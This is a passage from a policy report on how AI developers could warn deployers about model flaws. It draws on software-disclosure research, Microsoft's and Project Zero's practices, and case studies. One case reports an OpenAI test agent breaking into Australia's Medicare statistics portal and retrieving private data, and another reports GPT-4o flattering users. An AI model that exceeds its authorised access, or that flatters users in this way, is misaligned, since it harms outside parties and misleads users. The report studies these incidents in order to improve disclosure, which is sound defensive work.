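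Transferable vulnerabilities complicate the case for notifying deployers after a repair, because a weakness that one developer has fixed may remain in its competitors' models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Anthropic already has a similar practice for bugs that its model Claude finds in other people's conventional software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, when a bug reflects a pattern across many projects, the company aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the help they need before it publishes. A developer could likewise tell its competitors about a transferable vulnerability before it tells deployers, but it would need a deadline so that deployers didn't have to wait for the slowest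 competitor.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them. The developer can release a better version, but it cannot recall or repair the existing copies. Without a customer list, it can warn most users only through a public notice, which attackers can read too.

The benefit of warning deployers depends on who is running the model. A company that has built a product on the model's weights can respond to a warning by adding a check or moving to a newer version, which makes the product harder for outsiders to exploit. But if a criminal is running a private copy to do harm, there is no separate deployer who could intervene, so telling deployers how to bypass that model's safeguards would help the criminal without protecting anyone.

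Deadlines for publishing full details also suit open weights poorly. Once the developer fixes a model it serves, the details become mostly harmless, but details about open weights remain useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the old version, which could be years. Secrecy also protects open weights less, however, because attackers can experiment on their own copies indefinitely without the developer noticing. The best compromise is probably an early public notice that names the affected versions and gives a mitigation, but omits the steps to reproduce the flaw.

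### How much detail a notice needs

The parts of a notice differ in how much they help each side.

| Part of the notice | What a deployer can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Prepare staff and watch for further news | Start looking, with little idea where |
| Affected versions | Check whether the warning applies, and perhaps switch | Choose which products to try |
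| Conditions in which the flaw appears | Find past cases and target new checks | Search a much smaller area |
| Mitigation | Reduce the harm at once | Sometimes guess the conditions |
| Steps to reproduce the flaw | Test its own system and confirm that the mitigation works | Copy the method |

The most dangerous part of a warning is the steps to reproduce the flaw, and most deployers can manage without them. For example, an insurer can have a person check certain payments without knowing exactly how to fool the model. Some deployers will still want to test their systems, because their own instructions may reduce or worsen the flaw. The developer could run that test for them and report only the result.

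Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, has tried disclosing as little as possible at first. In July 2025, it began to announce, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, which company had received the report, which product was affected and when the deadline for publishing the details would expire (Willis, 2025). Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The announcements were meant for companies that build products on other companies' components. These companies cannot protect their customers until they add the supplier's fix to their own products, a step that Project Zero had found caused long delays. The security expert Bruce Schneier expressed "mixed feelings" about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

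Deployers of AI models are in much the same position as those companies, but being told only that a flaw exists would help them less. A phone maker can prepare to install a fix. An insurer told only that its model has a flaw would not know whether the flaw affected claims, customer emails or something it never uses the model for. A bare alert could be useful for the few days it takes the developer to prepare a mitigation, but it is a poor substitute for the mitigation itself.

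Instructions for mitigating a flaw can reveal how to exploit it. If the developer tells insurers to block a particular phrase, anyone who sees the notice learns the phrase. If it tells them to have a person approve every payment above a certain amount, an attacker learns almost nothing, but the insurers have to check many harmless claims. Because of this extra work, developers should give broad instructions only when a precise one would reveal the flaw.

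### Whether a restricted audience keeps the secret

Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft has for many years given a restricted group of security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can update their customers' defences. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), about 100 partners receive the details up to five days before the public. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one partner, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, for disclosing code from the programme that showed how to exploit a flaw.

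A more serious case followed in July 2025, when hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and compromised more than 400 systems. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft found that attacks had begun as early as 7 July. That timing fits a leak but does not prove one, since a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May and someone else could have discovered it independently.

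Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft, after investigating, restricted access for partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those partners now get general written descriptions instead of working exploit code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Microsoft still warned them, but with less information that an attacker could use.

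The count of one confirmed leak and one suspected leak in 17 years leaves out any that went unnoticed. Microsoft also selects its partners, which are security companies, while an AI developer's customers may include thousands of ordinary businesses. Developers of widely used models should therefore write each notice assuming that attackers will eventually read it.

### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows when a warning does more good than harm. Let the expected harm from attacks be 1 if the developer stays silent. A notice leads some deployers to protect themselves, which removes a share *m* of the exposure and leaves 1 − *m*. The notice leaks with probability *p*, and a leak multiplies attacks on the remaining exposure by 1 + *k*. On average, attacks on that exposure are therefore multiplied by (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (1 + *k*), which simplifies to 1 + *pk*. The result is:

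expected harm with a notice = (1 − *m*)(1 + *pk*)

The notice reduces harm if this is below 1. The table gives some invented examples.

| Situation | *m* | *p* | *k* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the exposure removed, leak unlikely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Little exposure removed, leak as likely as not | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| As in the second row, but the notice contains less detail | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
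| As in the third row, but the advice is easier to follow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| As in the second row, but no attacker can use the flaw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

The notice cuts expected harm by 30% in the first row and raises it by 80% in the second. In the third row, leaving out detail removes most of that increase, but the notice still does slightly more harm than good because so few deployers protect themselves. It would become worthwhile under those conditions if *m* exceeded 20%. A developer that cannot offer deployers useful advice about an exploitable flaw should therefore hesitate to describe it to them. If no attacker can use the flaw, *k* is zero, so the notice helps as long as at least one deployer acts on it.

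The formula treats *m* and *k* as separate, although a more detailed notice tends to raise both. It ignores the cost of the deployers' precautions and any pressure that a notice puts on the developer to repair the flaw. It also ignores the timing of a leak, which does less damage after most deployers have acted. It adds up harm without accounting for who bears it, and the deployers that fail to act may be small companies with no security staff. Finally, it assumes that attackers would not discover the flaw on their own.

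### What software studies found

The best evidence on how attackers respond to disclosure comes from conventional software. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data from 14 honeypots, which are computers that researchers connect to the internet solely to record attacks. They matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the vulnerabilities were secret, some were public without a patch, and others were public with one.

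To estimate the effect of publication, the study compared the change in attacks on published vulnerabilities with the change for those that were still secret. Publication added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A similar comparison found that patching an already public vulnerability reduced attacks by 0.48 per computer per day. Patching a secret vulnerability, which also reveals it, added 0.25, although that increase could be due to chance.

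These averages depend heavily on a few comparisons and on the method of analysis. Almost all of the effect of publication came from the first three of eight comparisons, which showed increases of 1.7 to 2.6 attacks a day. In the other five, the effect was close to zero. When the researchers used a regression to control for the fixed characteristics of each vulnerability, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a public vulnerability seemed to increase attacks. When they also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, patching again reduced attacks. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities were attacked.

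The results still give a rough idea of *k*. Secret vulnerabilities drew an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day, so the larger estimate of the effect of publication implies a *k* of about 1.3 and the smaller one about 0.2. Both are below the value of 2 used in the worked examples. Both are also based on full publication, sometimes with code for an attack, and a leaked notice without technical details would probably have a smaller effect. However, honeypots do not capture attacks on particular organisations, which a leaked notice may encourage most.

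The study also found that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if there was one. This danger is smaller for served models, because attackers get no patch to examine.

Disclosure can also lead to faster repairs. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, by two of them and others, which found that software companies release patches sooner when they face early disclosure. They also cite theoretical work concluding that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a deadline can push a company to repair a flaw in good time. A private notice to 2,000 customers might have some of the same effect, because they would ask when the repair was due.

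*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared two ways of revealing a vulnerability. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or security companies. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper.

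Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks that began sooner also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explained that attackers give up when an attack stops working, so the earlier end suggests that full disclosure also led defenders to act earlier. They warned against concluding that limited disclosure is always better.

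A flaw notice to deployers resembles limited disclosure, so the study gives some support to restricting the audience. It also suggests that the balance of benefit and harm depends on whether defenders can act on the information. If deployers can't mitigate a flaw, full disclosure could make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner. Full disclosure had a larger effect when many vulnerabilities were reported at once, and Mitra and Ransbotham thought this might be because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. This is another reason to keep minor flaws out of notices.

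### How AI has shortened the time to attack

The attackers in these studies often needed weeks to act, but recent times are much shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports data from the security company Rapid7 on the time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

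Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) cites a more striking estimate from another security company, Mandiant. Its average time to exploitation has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, so attacks now begin, on average, a week before a patch is available. AI is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the figure was already below zero in 2024. Both companies' measures also cover only exploited vulnerabilities, and most vulnerabilities are never exploited.

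Project Zero rewrote its rules in response to AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models help attackers find vulnerabilities faster and make several people more likely to discover the same one. They also let attackers work out a vulnerability from its patch so quickly that Project Zero now treats the delay between a patch and an attack as roughly zero. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year.

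Project Zero used to give companies 90 days to fix a vulnerability and then waited up to 30 more for customers to install the patch. Since 13 November 2026 it has published the details after 90 days whether or not a patch exists. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The new periods apply to vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and it aims for seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Once a patch is out, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. These rules cover flaws that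 Claude finds in other people's software and do not commit Anthropic to telling its customers about flaws in Claude.

Shorter deadlines do not ensure faster repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Although some of those reports were recent, it knew of patches for only 629, or about one in eight, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Software companies told Project Zero that an abrupt change in its deadlines could expose users while repairs were still under way. They also feared that a strict deadline would lead them to repair publicised flaws before more dangerous ones, and that companies unable to meet it might stop trying. A law on flaw notices could have similar side effects if it set one short deadline for every flaw.

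Faster attacks make leaks more dangerous, since deployers have less time to protect themselves. But they also make silence less safe, because attackers may discover the flaw on their own. If they do so with probability *r*, and this has the same effect as a leak, the expected harm from silence is 1 + *rk* instead of 1. The chance that attackers learn of the flaw after a notice is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*.

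In the example where a notice raised expected harm by 80%, an *r* of 0.5 gives an expected harm of 2 with silence and 2.25 with a notice, so the notice is only about 13% worse. If *r* is above about 0.73, the notice is better, even though deployers remove only a tenth of the exposure. Independent discovery is probably common for flaws that anyone with an ordinary account can find by trial and error. It is less likely for flaws that only the developer's private tools or access to the weights would reveal.

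### The danger of a central store

A law might also require developers to report flaws to the government, which would then hold details of unrepaired weaknesses in many companies' products. China's rules on software vulnerabilities, described in *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), illustrate the risk. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a patch exists. Researchers may not publish the vulnerability until a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

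The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency response centre. Through the centre's database, the reports can reach a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a contractor for the Chinese military. A report that a company files to get a flaw fixed may therefore help a spy exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

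There is some evidence from China that reporting software vulnerabilities can help attackers. The US congressional commission USCC concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this increase as a sign that fears about China's reporting rules had probably come true, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data does not establish a trend.

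Companies have reason to take the rules seriously. The ministry suspended a partnership with the Chinese technology company Alibaba for six months. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that it apparently did so because Alibaba had failed to tell it directly and promptly about Log4j, a severe vulnerability in widely used software, though the legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

A government with no wish to exploit the reports would still have to protect them from thieves. One break-in could reveal unrepaired flaws in every major model, whereas a leaked notice usually reveals a single flaw. The simplest protection is for the regulator to store less. It could learn promptly that a serious flaw exists, which versions it affects and what deployers should do, while the developer keeps the steps to reproduce the flaw and shows them to inspectors on request. A duty to warn deployers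 doesn't require a central store.

But a notice sent to a deployer in another country can end up with that country's government. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Chinese rules cover vulnerabilities in the products a company uses as well as in those it makes. If the rules apply to AI models, a deployer in China that received a notice about an exploitable flaw might have to pass it to the ministry within two days. A developer with customers there would have the same reason as Microsoft to send them only a general description, and a law that prescribes the contents of a notice should allow that.

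## What developers now tell deployers and what deployers can do with a warning

A legal duty to send flaw notices is worthwhile only if developers now tell deployers too little and deployers would do something useful with a warning. The evidence that developers say too little is fairly good, although most of it concerns announcements of changes rather than warnings about flaws. The best evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from outside AI, mainly from cars, computer security and medicine.

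### What developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about what they disclose once a model is in service. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The table shows how many of the nine follow some of the practices that matter most to a deployer.

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Keep a public changelog, a running list of changes | 8 of 9 |
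| Publish measured safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compare the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Document a way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| List the version that each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag changes that affect safety in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Offer a changelog that software can read automatically | 2 of 9 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model in service is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

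Developers publish a lot about a model at launch but much less about what happens to it afterwards. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages, and xAI used the model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. But only two of the nine companies mark safety-relevant changes as such in their changelogs.

The study also scored seven hosts on four separate criteria, and six of them met three. But hosts can keep a model in service long after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. If a developer considers a flaw closed because it has retired the model, customers still using the model through a host remain exposed to that flaw.

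Only one person assigned the scores, although a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one. The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so a developer that privately emailed its affected customers would get no credit for it. The scorecard question closest to flaw notices is whether the developer notifies its customers when something changes, but the paper does not discuss the answers.

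Even a perfect score would not show that a developer warns its customers about flaws, because a notice of a change need not disclose a flaw. The language gap in the insurance case was in the model from the start, so a developer could log every later change without mentioning it. When the developer fixed the gap, it might accurately log the change as "improved consistency in claims sorting", but insurers would not learn from that entry that they had been delaying valid claims since March.

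Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would make changes harder to hide. A large shift in a model's abilities would require new safety tests, and a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Developers would have to log changes to components such as safety filters or the standing instructions within a fixed period. These rules would help an insurer whose results suddenly got worse, but they would not reveal a flaw that had never changed.

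### What contracts add

The contracts between developers and deployers can make flaws harder to find. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, which means running standard tests on a model to measure or compare its performance. Cohere's terms forbid it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which they could interpret to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time said benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

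An insurer that tests its own claims system isn't obviously competing with the developer, so most of these clauses probably don't apply to it. An explicit ban on benchmarking is a bigger problem. It could, for example, stop twenty small insurers from sharing the cost of an auditor who compares several models for language gaps. Such a ban would also weaken the developers' position that customers are free to check for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall would remove this obstacle by protecting good-faith testing for audits or research.

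Developers do notify customers individually about some events. Anthropic, for instance, promised in its documentation in 2025 to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model they were using. A company that can email everyone who uses a model about its retirement can also email them about a flaw, but developers have not committed to doing so. A large insurer could try to negotiate such a commitment, but small deployers probably lack the bargaining power, as the 2023 review of "as is" terms suggested.

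### How warnings have reached people in practice

Some recent cases have precise dates, so it is possible to compare when a developer knew of a problem with when it told anyone.

#### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

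The new version did well on the standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on X that day and said that fixes were coming. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day. It published a statement on its website on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the full account on 2 May.

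The testers' unease was a suspicion rather than credible evidence of a flaw, so a duty to warn about known flaws would have begun on about 27 April. OpenAI responded quickly, with a post from Altman that day and a formal statement two days later. But it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT in future and to explain their known limitations, but this promise does not cover the models it sells to other companies.

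#### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's case shows how a public notice can miss customers who use a model through a hosting company. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug introduced on 5 August 2025 that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, where the answers were worse. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and a routine change on 29 August caused the first bug to misroute many more requests, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August.

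Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and made its first repairs on 2 and 4 September. On 9 September it posted a notice on its status page, reproduced in its *Model output quality* (2025), giving the models and dates for two of the bugs. The full account came out on 17 September.

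The status page listed only Anthropic's own services as affected. According to the full account, the server bug also affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and a tiny number of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The notice of 9 September also described the bug as resolved, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI until 16 September, and it was still being rolled out on Bedrock when the full account appeared. A company that used Claude through Bedrock and relied on the status page would have concluded that it had nothing to check.

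#### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The longest delay followed an incident in which a model harmed an outsider. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent under internal testing broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and retrieved both public and private data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

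OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past test runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff began checking the report and strengthening the system on Monday 14 September, and they confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

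OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company has since apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it should have notified the government promptly.

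Services Australia was a victim rather than a customer, so this was not a failure to warn a deployer, but it is still relevant to the design of flaw notices. Anyone could have exploited the vulnerability while OpenAI completed its account, and the agency needed only a few lines to start work. A rule could require developers to send a short notice as soon as they have credible evidence of a flaw and explain it later. It could also require customers to name a contact, so that warnings aren't left in a general inbox.

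#### What the dates have in common

| Case | When the developer knew | Whom it told, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | By 27 April 2025 | The public, in Altman's post on 27 April and a website statement on 29 April | Same day for the post, 2 days for the statement |
| Bugs in Claude | By 2 to 4 September 2025, when it made the first repairs | Readers of its status page, by 9 September | Up to a week |
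| Medicare portal | By 12 August 2026 | The affected agency, by email on 10 September | 29 days |

The two quick disclosures concerned problems that users had already noticed and complained about in public, so the developer had little to gain from silence. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, which the company took a month to disclose. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the breach was also much more sensitive legally and politically. But the theory of disclosure predicts this difference when outsiders have no particular reason to infer anything from silence. The language gap is like the Medicare breach in that no insurer can see it.

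Cases like these also give too favourable a picture of voluntary disclosure, because they are known only because somebody eventually disclosed them.

OpenAI has since made broader commitments. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for publicly reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or users intend. It released six such reports the same day, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would introduce immediate incident reporting. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, welcomed the commitments but objected that they came "only when a parliament asked for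 them".

Public reports are useful to researchers, but a deployer has to find them and work out whether its own product has the problem. Of the disclosures described here, only the Medicare email went directly to an organisation that had to act on it. So the claim that voluntary disclosure falls short is reasonably well supported for direct warnings about flaws that outsiders can't see. It is much weaker for obvious flaws in popular products, because developers already have strong reasons to explain those.

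### What an insurer could do with a warning

A deployer that receives a flaw notice can respond in several ways, and the costs differ widely, as the insurance case shows. Suppose an insurer's model marks 800 claims a month as suspicious, including the 400 wrongly marked in the original example. A notice arrives three months after the affected version went into service. A person needs 15 minutes to check a marked claim and five minutes to sort an unmarked one from scratch.

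| Response | In the insurance case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change version | Return to an older version without the gap | The developer may have withdrawn it, and its other flaws return |
| Filter the outputs | Of little use, because a wrongful mark looks just like a correct one | Works only for flaws with a recognisable sign |
| Add human review | A second person checks all 800 marked claims | 200 hours a month |
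| Suspend the use | Staff sort all 20,000 claims by hand | About 1,670 hours a month |
| Recheck past decisions | Staff reopen the 2,400 claims marked since the version went into service | 600 hours, once |

Human review is the obvious choice here. If the reviewers catch 80% of the wrongful marks, the number of valid claims delayed each month falls from 400 to 80, and the gap between the two language groups falls from 200 claims to 40. The insurer doesn't need to know anyone's language background, since the reviewers check every marked claim. Reviewers may be inclined to trust the model's marks, but the insurer could reduce this problem by mixing in some unmarked claims and not telling reviewers which are which.

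Filters work better for other flaws. One of the bugs in Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Once it knew about the bug, a deployer could have blocked such answers with a few lines of code. No filter would have caught the server bug, which only made answers worse.

A deployer that stays on a fixed version of a model avoids silent updates but keeps the flaw until it decides to switch, so it needs a notice more than a customer whose version updates automatically. It also needs to know whether the new version is better for its purpose. An insurer that switched to a version with a smaller language gap but a higher overall error rate could delay more claims.

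Rechecking past decisions depends most on what the notice contains. The insurer reopens 2,400 claims if the notice gives the dates of the affected versions, but without those dates an insurer that had used the developer's models for two years would have to reopen 19,200, which would take 4,800 hours. Few companies would do that voluntarily. The repairs described in Anthropic's account could not help anyone whose work had already suffered, but customers could use the dates and model names to work out which work to recheck.

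At $40 an hour, the 200 hours of review cost $8,000 a month and prevent 320 wrongful delays, or $25 for each. An insurer might not spend that money, because most of the benefit goes to the claimants. But once it has received a notice, the insurer can no longer say that it didn't know about the flaw. If a claimant sues over a later delay, the unread or ignored notice is evidence against the insurer. That legal risk may be a stronger motive than preventing the 320 delays.

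### How people respond to warnings elsewhere

There is little direct evidence on how companies respond to flaw notices from AI developers, because developers have sent so few. A notice about a setting provides some limited evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool, Claude Code, because long pauses made the tool appear frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added start-up notices and a visible control so that people could raise the setting again, but most users left it unchanged. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

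Some of those users may have kept the setting because they preferred faster answers. But the episode suggests that a developer should repair a flaw centrally when it can, rather than rely on customers to make the change. Notices are then most useful before the repair, and for decisions that customers have already made.

#### Vehicle recalls

Car makers must write to owners when a vehicle has a safety defect, and the repair is free. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Auto Safety* (2011), found that owners had brought in only about two thirds of recalled vehicles. The rest stayed on the road, though their owners had probably heard about the defect. That is a disappointing result for a free repair, but the letters still had a large effect, because hardly any owner would have discovered most of those defects alone.

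An insurer should respond to a warning more reliably than a car owner does, because it has staff to handle such messages, while the owner has to leave the car at a garage for a day. But the car owner may have more reason to act, because the defect threatens the owner, whereas the language gap threatens people other than the insurer.

#### Software vulnerabilities

Security researchers have run experiments on warnings, which give better evidence than recall figures because they compare people who receive a message with people who don't. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software discovered in April 2014, left a large share of the web's secure sites exposed. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues later scanned the internet for machines that were still vulnerable, emailed the operators of some of them, and delayed the message to the others. The operators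 who got the early warning patched nearly 50% more machines even though Heartbleed had been headline news for weeks, so a direct message evidently adds something to general publicity.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li et al., 2016) tested different kinds of message about several other security problems. Detailed messages sent directly to the people responsible worked best. They led an additional 11% of contacts to act, compared with a group that received no message. But most recipients still did nothing, and many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem.

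These results suggest that a notice should go to a named person at the deployer and say exactly what is wrong, except where detail would help attackers. The results also give a cautious estimate of the benefit. If only 11% of the 2,000 insurers responded to a notice by adding human review, those 220 insurers would together prevent about 70,000 wrongful delays a month. If two thirds responded, as car owners do, the figure would be about 427,000. The true rate could well be higher than 11%, because the researchers were strangers to the people they emailed, whereas an insurer has a contract with its developer.

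#### Breach notification laws

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) examined a legal duty to warn, so their study is the closest to the question of a law on flaw notices. From 2003 onward, American states began to require companies to tell people when their personal data had been exposed. Because states adopted these laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in reported identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with the change in states that had not. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

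An effect of 6% is small but plausible. Many identity thefts have nothing to do with a breach, and a person who gets a letter has limited options, such as asking a credit agency to block new accounts. The data are also imperfect, because many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their details.

The laws may have worked by prompting people who received a warning to protect themselves, or by prompting companies to improve their security to avoid having to send one. The study can't fully separate the two effects. Both would be welcome in AI, and the law would produce the second even if every deployer ignored its notices. A developer that has to tell 2,000 insurers about a language gap has a reason to look for it before release, unless the law also makes it profitable not to look.

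A deployer warned of a flaw can do more than someone who receives a data breach letter. The letter arrives after the data have leaked, but a warned insurer can still prevent next month's wrongful delays. This is a reason to expect flaw notices to have a larger effect than breach letters, though nobody has measured it.

### Whether too many notices would be ignored

If developers had to report every known flaw, deployers might stop reading. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were correct, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has dismissed fifty pointless alerts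 may also dismiss the one that matters, an effect known as alert fatigue.

Deployers get flaw notices far less often than doctors get alerts, so comparing the two exaggerates the risk. But a company that uses six models through two hosts could receive several hundred notices a year if the threshold for sending them were low, and some would be duplicates.

The usual remedy is to rank warnings by severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals whose software used the same drug information. The first hospital displayed alerts differently by severity, and the second treated them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital did not let doctors override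 those. Other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

The AI equivalent of blocking the prescriptions is to withdraw a model version that has a dangerous flaw. A developer that serves its own model can do this and move every customer to another version without waiting for any of them to read a message. This may be right for a flaw that could kill someone, but it would be excessive for the language gap, because a sudden change of version could break the insurers' systems and introduce new errors.

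Even an imperfect threshold for sending notices can be much better than none. Suppose a deployer has time to deal with 20 notices a year but receives 200, ten of which are serious. If it can't tell which are serious without doing the work, it will deal with only one serious flaw on average. If a threshold cuts the total to 15 but wrongly excludes two of the serious flaws, the deployer can deal with all 15 notices, including the eight remaining serious ones.

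Deciding which flaws are serious is hard because a single severity score can't suit both an insurer and a games company. The developer could instead state which uses a flaw affects, such as insurance claims, hiring or lending, and let each deployer choose which uses it wants warnings about.

The developer could put flaws below the threshold in a list that customers can search, without sending anyone a message. An insurer that started getting more complaints could then look up its version of the model and find the explanation, and an insurer choosing a new model could read the list before signing a contract.

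## Standard flaw reports and how they would reach deployers

A company that uses six models through two hosts could receive flaw notices in eight different formats, and someone would have to read each one to learn which version it covered. With conventional software, companies can use shared identifiers and databases to do much of this matching. Several groups have proposed similar systems for AI, but most of them started from the problem of how a person who finds a flaw can tell the developer.

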